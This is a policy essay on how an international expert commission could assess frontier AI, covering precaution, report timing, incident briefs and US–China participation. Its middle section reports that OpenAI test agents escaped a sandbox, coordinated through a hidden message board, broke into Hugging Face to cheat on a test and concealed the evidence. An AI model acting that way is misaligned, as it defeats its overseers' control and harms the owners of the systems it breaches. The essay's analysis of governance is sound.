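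Anthropic had set its threshold in advance and given outsiders unusual access, yet people could still disagree about whether the threshold had been reached. They could not settle this from the published report because Anthropic had redacted most of METR's reasoning about the role of AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. To have a usable warning sign, a Commission would have to decide in advance how to measure it, what margin of error to accept, who would judge it and what the judges could publish.

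A warning sign can also fail when governments need it most. METR's tests became unreliable above 16 hours because the best models could solve many of the hardest tasks. Some dangers may also give so little warning that a government that waited for a signal would respond too late.

### Policies that work in several futures

A government can also look for a policy that would turn out tolerably well whatever happens. One method compares policies by their "regret", which is how much more a policy costs in a given future than the best policy for that future. The government then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The costs below are invented for illustration and include both the harm from AI and the price of the policy.

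| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Build testing and emergency capacity | 5 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Restrict frontier AI now | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

Waiting is the best policy if progress stalls, but it costs 80 more than restrictions if progress accelerates. Restrictions cost 40 more than waiting if progress stalls. This method does not require estimates of how likely each future is. It selects building capacity because that policy never costs more than 30 above the best choice, although it is the best policy in only one of the three futures.

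The government still has to estimate the costs, and the best choice can depend on the cost that experts know least about. If building capacity would cost 70 instead of 50 in a future of accelerating progress, its largest regret would rise to 50 and restrictions would become the better choice. Experts who could not agree on the probability of a disaster might then disagree about its size. But they could use the table to identify which estimate matters most and concentrate their research on it.

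### Whether to act before the evidence is clear

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The same argument applies to AI if some mistakes are permanent. A country that restricts AI too much can relax its rules later, but it may have no way to regain control of an escaped AI system or undo a pandemic. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They fear that companies will build an AI that can replace their researchers before they know how to make it safe, and that China could steal the technology.

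Opponents can reply that caution also does irreversible harm. The UN Panel's members report that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and saved thousands from blindness. A pause on frontier development would not stop that programme, but it could delay treatments that more capable systems might help to find, and some patients would die in the meantime. A country that paused alone might also lose its lead to one that took fewer precautions.

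There are also reasons not to act on speculative harms at all. People can imagine any number of disasters, and a government that tried to prevent every one would have little money or freedom left for anything else. The evidence may also be less alarming than it looks. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people who panicked over METR's chart in the spring had overlooked its restriction to software tasks and a 50% success rate. Rules are also hard to repeal once officials and companies have adapted to them, even if the danger never appears.

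A harm can be likely even if it has never happened. If governments required proof that a new kind of accident was possible, they would usually get it only from the first accident, which with some technologies might cause unacceptable harm. Deciding to wait for better evidence also relies on a forecast that nothing irreversible will happen before that evidence arrives. Forecasters have been surprised in 2026, so there is little reason to be confident in that forecast.

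The argument for precaution is strongest when a measure is cheap and easy to reverse. A government that pays for independent tests or requires companies to report accidents loses little if AI progress stalls, and learns something if progress continues. Expiry dates would also reduce the danger of keeping a mistaken restriction for decades. A long pause is much more expensive, so its supporters need better evidence that the danger is serious and close.

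### Decisions that need a date

An assessment can therefore be useful without a forecast, because many decisions do not depend on when AI reaches a particular level. A country that trains people to test AI models will need them whether the milestones in the two forecasts arrive in 2027 or 2050. The Commission could also tell governments which abilities would be dangerous, how to recognise them, and which safeguards currently fail.

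The Commission would have to say something about timing, because the case for an immediate pause is much stronger if there is a 50% chance of AI surpassing the best human experts before 2028 than if even a less demanding milestone has only a 20% chance of being reached by 2039. If the Commission refused to discuss dates, governments would be left to choose the forecaster they liked best. It could instead publish its members' forecasts, ask every forecaster about the same milestone, and report how accurate their earlier predictions were.

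## How findings are timed and delivered to governments

A government can use an assessment only if it arrives before the decision it concerns, but experts who hurry make more mistakes. The bodies that a Commission on Frontier AI might copy balance speed and accuracy differently. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and IPBES takes about three years per assessment. The UN Panel must report every year, and its members can issue thematic briefs in between.

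### What time buys and what delay costs

The UN Panel's July 2026 report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become over several intervals if that pace continued.

| Interval | Duration | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
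| One IPCC cycle | 6 years | About 1,250-fold | About 260,000-fold |
| One IPBES assessment | 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| One UN Panel annual report | 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| From OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach to the UN Panel's brief on it | 62 days | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

The top rows suggest that if a body followed the IPCC's timetable, governments would rely for years on findings about obsolete AI systems, although the rows are not forecasts. Even when governments want a climate report sooner, they can wait nearly three years. They asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and received it in October 2018.

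Review takes up much of a long assessment cycle. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, calls the IPCC and IPBES cycles "infamously long" but says they allow enough review for the reports to withstand scientific scrutiny. A slower timetable also makes it easier to recruit volunteers with other jobs and to find authors in countries with few specialists. Officials who comment on drafts know what a report contains before it comes out and feel some ownership of it.

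Delay makes findings out of date and, less obviously, leaves regulators more reliant on the companies they regulate. A regulator writing rules for AI testing in the fifth year of a reporting cycle will not wait for the next report. They will use whatever information is available, and much of it comes from those companies.

The United Nations University (2025) concluded that technologies such as AI need faster reporting than traditional scientific panels provide. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that the UN Panel's working groups each report every six months. That would help with some subjects more than others, because a chapter on what models can do may be wrong within months, whereas economists may need several years of data to see how AI affects productivity. Annual revisions would come too late for the chapter on capabilities and add little to the one on productivity.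 A Commission could instead update its findings on capabilities several times a year and review the economic evidence every two or three years.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has some freedom to work like this. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the members say they will update their findings throughout the year and issue briefs on new developments as they arise.

### How the UN Panel wrote its first report

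The members wrote the July report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones. In that time they also had to work out most of their own procedures, which resolution 79/325 had left to them.

Three months is enough for 40 experts to summarise research they already know, but it gives them little time for the two rounds of outside review that an IPCC draft goes through, or for finding relevant work in unfamiliar fields and languages. The members acknowledged these limits and called the report preliminary.

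The members had to publish their report before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on Monday 6 July, and they did so on Wednesday 1 July. Unless officials had seen an advance copy, they had two full working days and a weekend to read a report on seven domains, consult their ministries and decide what to say about it. A large foreign ministry could divide the work among several departments, but a small delegation would have struggled. Publishing a month earlier would have left the members even less time to write this first report. That reason will not apply to the next one, because they have known for months that the second Dialogue is in May 2027.

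### The Hugging Face brief as a test of speed

The UN Panel's first thematic brief gives a better idea of how fast such a body can respond to an event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a restricted environment, communicated with one another when they were supposed to work separately, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them on the test.

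| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion by AI agents |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' secret message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
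| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief |

The dates of OpenAI's disclosures come from the company's posts and from *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (Metz) gives the date of Hugging Face's first notice.

The brief appeared 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is very fast for an international assessment. OpenAI did not publish its full account until 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure, so the members could not have used it sooner. They needed only another 26 days to produce the brief.

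An earlier brief would also have been worse. OpenAI (2026) called its findings of 21 July preliminary and described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The post did not mention the message board. According to Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some "sacrificed" themselves to benefit the group. The July post focused mainly on security lessons, but by August OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) had whole sections on misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. If the UN Panel had published in July, it might have told governments about a serious security failure and missed the coordination among agents.

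Earlier and fuller disclosure of incidents by companies could therefore save more time than faster writing by experts. Governments can force companies to disclose this way, but an international body cannot.

### What the members found

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of the brief, calls the breach one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of how people might lose control of AI. The panel's members define loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

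Their main argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure. If an AI system makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, developers can often fix the problem by making it more competent. But if it is competently pursuing the wrong goal, making it better at planning can make matters worse. The members say the breach was the second kind. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, they write that the agents pursued a goal nobody had assigned, which was to cheat on the test and hide the evidence.

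The members also found that several safeguards had failed at once, including network isolation, monitoring and incident response. They thought basic security practices had been part of the problem, but were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. They also pointed out that such failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

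The brief contains no recommendations. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options governments might consider. The members also declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. This is reasonable, because a single incident shows that something can happen but gives little evidence of how often it will. They added that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

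The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was bolder in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), its press release for the brief, where it wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and stressed that the conditions did not reflect those in its products. The breach is therefore weak evidence about those safeguards, but much stronger evidence about the isolated environment, which OpenAI still expected to contain the agents, and about the agents' efforts to hide their cheating.

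### Whose account the brief relied on

The members used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and other research rather than investigating the breach themselves. METR's work was the main independent check on OpenAI, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The brief covers activity from May to July, so for most of that period its readers depend largely on OpenAI's own account.

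Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in their report. This is reassuring about the week they studied, but six days is a short time to examine the behaviour of more than a thousand agents.

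The UN Panel's brief added few new facts to the 91 pages METR and Redwood had already published on the breach. But a government without AI specialists would have struggled to read two long technical reports, judge how far to trust each, and work out what they meant for other AI systems. The brief did this for every government at once, just as their leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly.

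To publish the brief quickly, the UN Panel released it as an "advance unedited version", the UN's term for a document that has not yet had the usual editing. The members will post any updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones. On the day of publication, Guterres invited outside experts, including those at AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the UN Panel, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). This allows scrutiny after publication, but critics will have less reason to take part if they cannot see how their comments were handled. The members could publish the comments with their own replies, as the IPCC does.

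The main published criticism so far, from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, concerned how much responsibility the members assigned to OpenAI rather than the accuracy of their facts. A longer review might not have settled that disagreement, because it is partly about which lesson matters most.

### From Geneva to New York

Governments discussed the July report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They had no decision to make there. Resolution 79/325 leaves consultations on "common understandings" to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, so the first was for presenting evidence and exchanging views.

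The Dialogue's clearest result was attendance. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. That is close to the 118 countries that his advisory body had found outside earlier AI initiatives. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the Dialogue seems to have reached most of the countries that earlier efforts had missed. It is less clear whether their officials learned anything they could use at home.

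The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will matter more because governments will be trying to agree on priorities. By then the brief on the Hugging Face breach will be about eight months old, and some of its findings may need updating. The members can update them before the Dialogue, since they can issue new briefs at any time.

### Countries without their own experts

A report written for all governments is most useful to those that have people who can apply it. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in November that rich countries had about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents and poor countries had six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A health ministry that reads about AI agents breaking into computer systems may have nobody to ask whether its own hospitals are vulnerable.

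The UN Panel's work on languages shows how findings could be more useful to such countries. In November its members published a brief on why testing AI in local languages matters. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Vukosi Marivate, a member from the University of Pretoria, said models perform worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and may also be less safe in them. A government buying an AI system can act on this immediately by asking the supplier for test results in the languages its citizens speak, though it still needs somebody to check those results.

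The UN supports a network of 27 centres for AI training and cooperation in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres has also proposed a fund to help countries build their AI expertise, with an initial target of about $3 billion. No donors had been named as of late November, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The UN has also suggested that countries in a region share computing power.

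While governments look for the money, a Commission could hold sessions with officials from a region after each report, which would cost less. A few of the report's authors would explain the findings and answer questions about local problems. They would also learn which questions the next report should cover. They would have to avoid giving policy advice, which would be difficult when a minister asked them directly what to do.

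### The Call for Control and the Barbados summit

On 21 September, the day the brief came out, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at UN headquarters. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published on the Finnish president's website, lists 22 original signatories. They include the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain, the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa and the European Commission, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the signatories represent 20 countries and the Commission, one country fewer than some news reports counted. The United States and China were not among them.

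The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess its risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

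The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it does not create an agency or say where the thresholds should be. Matthias Spielkamp, the director of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with large fines or prison sentences for executives, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His objection also bears on who the Commission should write for, because prosecutors and national regulators can already act on evidence about an incident. Writing only for UN diplomats would neglect some of the officials best placed to use its work.

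At the summit in Barbados two months later, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that he wanted independent oversight to back it. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of frontier models, and support for countries to put these measures into practice.

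The summit's closing appeal was more modest, calling on states only to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The organisers had not aimed for a treaty, and the final statement made no firm funding commitments. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

### Sequence and influence

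The UN Panel reported in July and published its brief in September, and leaders called for oversight in September and November. This order of events does not show that the experts influenced the leaders.

The brief probably did not inspire the Call for Control, because the two came out on the same day. Some signatories may have seen a draft, but the Call does not mention the UN Panel. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had acted because people at AI companies had expressed concerns, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call also refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. The Hugging Face breach and the companies' warnings most likely prompted both documents. The July report could still have had some effect, since it came out almost 12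 weeks earlier and the Call cites warnings from "leading scientists".

Guterres's appeal in Barbados is also weak evidence of the UN Panel's influence, because he had supported an international AI watchdog in 2023, long before the Panel existed, and was one of the Panel's main supporters. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council on 24 November that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and that governments should use it to agree on common baselines for frontier AI. His remarks show that he finds the Panel useful, but not that its findings changed his mind.

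Better evidence would come from governments that had no firm position beforehand. Researchers could ask negotiators which documents they had used, or compare drafts of a policy from before and after a report. A national testing rule that adopted the UN Panel's definition of loss of control would be a modest but convincing sign of the Panel's influence. Researchers can look for such signs in the negotiations on a framework if someone keeps the drafts.

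### Assessing AI and overseeing it

Støre compared the institution proposed in the Call to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body would do a different job from the Commission on Frontier AI or the UN Panel. Suppose a trial finds that a new model lets half of a group of novices complete the steps for making a dangerous virus. An assessment body would judge whether the trial was sound and what it implied. A standards body would decide whether half was too many. An inspector would check whether a company had released a model that exceeded the limit.

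These jobs need different powers. Experts who review research can work from published studies, and nobody has to obey them. A standards body has to weigh the danger against the medical research that a limit might prevent. Governments have to answer for that choice, although scientists can inform it. Inspectors need a legal right to enter buildings and see confidential information, and a company they accuse needs a chance to defend itself.

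There is a good case for having one organisation assess the science, set standards and carry out inspections. Its inspectors would see evidence that companies do not publish, and the lack of such evidence is one of the UN Panel's greatest weaknesses. The assessment team would know which questions the standards team needed to answer, and the standards team would be more likely to read the findings of colleagues in the same organisation.

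However, if a finding automatically led to restrictions, the science could suffer, because companies and governments would have much more reason to fight over it. The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for faster AI research was fairly civil because little depended on the answer. If crossing the threshold had obliged Anthropic to stop development, its competitors would have wanted a high estimate and its investors a low one. The experts might also have hesitated to publish a figure that could cost a company billions of dollars.

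Companies might also become less open. A developer may describe a failure frankly to researchers who want to understand it, but consult its lawyers first if the same organisation can penalise the developer. An organisation that writes safety rules also has a reason to avoid finding that they do not work. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules, so investigators can blame a bad rule without criticising their own employer.

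Ho and colleagues gave the jobs to separate institutions. Separate staff, budgets and leadership would make it harder for people with money at stake to influence a scientific finding, though they will still try as soon as a rule refers to it, whoever employs the scientists. Separation would also let governments that reject international inspection continue to accept the science.

Separate bodies can still work together, as they do under the ozone treaty, whose parties must reconsider their controls based on the scientists' reports. A framework on AI could require governments to respond in writing to each assessment within a few months. An inspection agency could also share its results with the Commission, after removing companies' secrets, to give the experts better evidence without making them responsible for enforcement.

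The power to convene states when AI crosses a threshold would be the hardest to divide between experts and governments, because somebody has to announce that it has happened. Even if governments agreed in advance on the threshold and their response, they would need a rule for results within the margin of error. Without one, the experts would in practice decide whether to call an emergency meeting, and would face the pressure that separating the two roles was meant to spare them.

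## Whether the United States, China and others would take part

An emergency meeting about a dangerous AI model would achieve little without the country whose company built it, probably the United States or China. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, and their companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Other governments can keep a model out of their own markets, but only the US or Chinese government could order most frontier developers to stop building one.

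A government can support an assessment body by taking part in its work, giving it evidence or accepting its findings, and can do any of these without the others. China voted for the UN Panel's members, but that does not oblige it to hand over data. The United States voted against them, yet much of the evidence for the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach came from an American company's disclosures.

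### Votes and withdrawals

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: resolution 79/325 creates the UN Panel | Let it pass without a vote | Supported it |
| February 2026: second full Safety Report | Commented on drafts but declined to back the final version | Backed it |
| February 2026: appointment of the UN Panel's members | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| September 2026: launch of the Call for Control | Did not sign | Did not sign |

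The American position hardened within weeks of the resolution creating the UN Panel. When the General Assembly adopted that resolution, the United States could have demanded a vote and opposed it, but chose not to. The same day, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

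*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the Trump administration expects international bodies to produce burdensome rules and thinks China's influence over those bodies is growing. The administration would rather spread American standards by selling American AI. Kratsios also dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation", so he saw little need for global rules to prevent it.

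In February 2026 the American delegate insisted, "with sovereignty in mind", on a recorded vote on the UN Panel's members. She urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). At the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American to a UN inspection unit without a vote, so Washington was not rejecting all UN expert bodies. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel's members, as did Russia.

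The United States also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, although the previous edition had named its Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed the decision, but the department did not explain it, so it is unclear whether American officials disliked the report's contents or were avoiding international commitments in general.

The most direct precedent for whether the United States would join a Commission on Frontier AI is President Trump's order of 7 January 2026 to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES, which the Commission would copy. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives only the general reason that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". The administration complained that many of the organisations promote "radical climate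 policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

A country cannot formally leave the IPCC, because every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. It can only stop attending, nominating authors and paying. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) shows that the United States did all three in 2025. It missed two plenaries that year, after attending every one since 1988. In practice, the American government has left the IPCC. Trump also told agencies to withdraw from IPBES "as soon as possible" and to stop supporting it. The same administration would be very unlikely to join a new body modelled on these two.

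### China's support for the UN and its own organisation

China has consistently backed the UN's work on AI, partly out of self-interest. CSIS argues that China's leaders see the UN as a place to win goodwill and weaken American leadership while the United States stays away. At the Security Council, a Chinese vice foreign minister condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", apparently meaning American limits on chip exports. When the Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members, China asked them to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". That request would please most developing countries without requiring China to reveal anything about its own models.

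China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang suggested in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it would not do the Commission's job. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a discussion among AI policy experts, some of whom pointed out that the organisation had no Western participants and few African ones. They thought it had more to do with appearances than firm commitments.

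### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China began to cooperate directly in September 2026, when they agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not agree on a name for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government to "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

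More importantly, the governments have not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek news site InfoCom pointed out. Officials had prepared for the agreement in talks on trade and the economy, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Neither announcement included a role for scientists.

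In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. If they do, each could learn things about testing that no international panel has been able to find out.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. No written statement included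 the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so nobody outside the two governments can check exactly what they promised.

Around the same time, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government seems willing to discuss AI's dangers with China, its main competitor, but not to let an international body issue judgments about them.

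### What other governments want

The European Union cares most about the UN Panel's scientific independence, and it wants groups outside government to take part in the Global Dialogue. Britain asked the Panel's members to publish how they write reports and handle disagreements. Ukraine abstained in February because it objected to the Panel's Russian member, who works for a state-owned bank, but its delegate supported the Panel itself.

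Developing countries want a share in decisions about AI and help using it. Brookings reports that when the organisers of the Global Dialogue consulted participants, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. A Commission that studied only the dangers of frontier models would therefore offer many governments little of what they want. The Commission could attract them by training their officials and scientists, which would also help them use its findings.

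### Distrust of the UN and fear of rules

The American government currently distrusts the UN too much to take part in a UN assessment of AI, but founding the Commission outside the UN might not solve the problem. Trump's memorandum lists both the IPCC and IPBES as non-UN organisations, and the Safety Report is not a UN project either. CSIS interpreted Kratsios's speech as showing scepticism about voluntary agreements as well as UN rules.

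The United States does join international groups that it leads. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. It therefore seems to object less to international cooperation than to bodies that it does not control and that might hold back its companies.

Evidence has still got out despite this distrust. Reviewers from leading American AI companies commented on the 2026 Safety Report, which the US government would not back. Microsoft and Meta also joined the discussion when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, although American officials stayed away.

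Some of the distrust comes from a fear that findings will lead to rules. The American delegate warned the General Assembly against trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, even though the UN Panel has no power to regulate. Her concern had some basis, because Guterres has urged governments to use the Panel's evidence to agree on common baselines for frontier AI. A Commission could avoid recommending policies, but it could not stop other governments from citing its findings to support their own recommendations.

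Yet a government that fears regulation also has a good reason to take part. Governments that participate in the IPCC can get figures they dislike dropped from its summaries, as happened in 2014. Carbon Brief points out that the United States, by contrast, will have no say over the wording of the next climate reports. Fear of regulation therefore mainly makes governments less willing to accept findings. It can also discourage them from supplying evidence, since officials may worry that another country will use a test result they share to argue for restricting their companies.

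### Secrecy and rivalry

Governments can send delegates to meetings and approve reports without revealing secrets, so secrecy is mainly an obstacle to getting evidence from them. The United States now has a formal process that could produce much of the evidence a Commission would want. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, and officials use a classified procedure to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Brookings, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA run the process, and the civilian standards agency only advises them.

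Intelligence agencies have their own reasons not to share what they learn. Announcing that a model could break into a particular kind of computer system would warn the people who use that system, but it would also reveal a weakness that the agencies' own hackers might want to exploit. Companies have a simpler reason to keep test results private, because competitors can use them to judge how good the next model is.

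A Commission could ask national testers for less than their full results. They could all answer the same question, such as whether any model had helped novices complete a set of dangerous laboratory steps, without sharing the details. Readers would then have to trust each government's answer. Governments can also share methods without saying what they found, as Bessent expects the United States and China to do. Some experts at the Brookings discussion suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only official institutions and evaluators.

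Rivalry between the United States and China has not stopped them from talking. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, but Trump and Xi still met three days later. Rivalry has not kept China out of the UN's work either, and may even have encouraged it to take part, since American absence gives China more room to influence that work.

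Rivalry does more harm when countries have to share evidence or accept findings. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants the other to know exactly how far ahead or behind it is. Bessent has also said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes this may reject a sound scientific finding that supports slower development because China would gain from it.

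Findings about dangers that both countries face should be easier to accept. A pandemic that amateurs started with the help of AI would threaten both China and the United States, whichever country had built the model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks even as they compete over almost everything else. The September agreement fits that view, but it commits neither government to any particular judgement of those risks.

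### Competition among overlapping bodies

Governments can already choose from many international efforts on AI. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and its president signed the Call for Control in September. It is also represented on the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members and first met in July. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the American and Chinese governments are both absent from that commission. Scientific reviews are also growing in number. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, expects a separate report on AI safety from the Global South and wants these efforts to be better connected (Finlay (2026), *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

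Kazakhstan's example shows that a government can take part in several bodies despite this competition. Doing so takes up officials' time, which is a serious burden for a small foreign ministry, and companies may tire of answering similar questions from different experts. The greater danger is that competing bodies could make findings less widely accepted, because if two of them reach different conclusions about a model, a government can quote whichever suits it. However, most of these organisations promote trade, access to AI or technical standards, so few would compete directly with a Commission that assessed the science.

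China has been especially active on standards. Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed Chinese academy is leading an effort at the ITU to build a shared system for testing AI models. The people who write such tests help to decide what counts as a safe model, so a Commission that relied on the results would need to examine the tests too. American experts might be reluctant to accept the tests if their government had played little part in writing them.

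### All states or only a few

Universal membership gives an assessment the strongest claim to represent all countries, including those that have to live with AI they did not build, but it is slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said that finding agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. The UN Panel avoids much of this difficulty because states do not approve its reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN's approach cannot counter American and Chinese dominance of the technology, but can help other countries strengthen their collective position.

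A small group of states that build AI could move faster and might share confidential evidence. Since the United States and China dominate frontier AI, the smallest useful group has two members, and their new dialogue already brings them together. But such a group would not have to publish anything, so other governments would learn only what the two chose to tell them and would have good reason to wonder what was missing. China has warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", so it might find a larger exclusive group hard to defend.

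Combining the two arrangements would be better than choosing one. Every country could take part in the Commission, which would publish its findings, while states with frontier developers discussed secret test results in a smaller group. That group could tell the Commission whether the results contradicted a published finding, without explaining how. This limited disclosure might stop the Commission from reassuring the world about a danger that two governments knew to be real.

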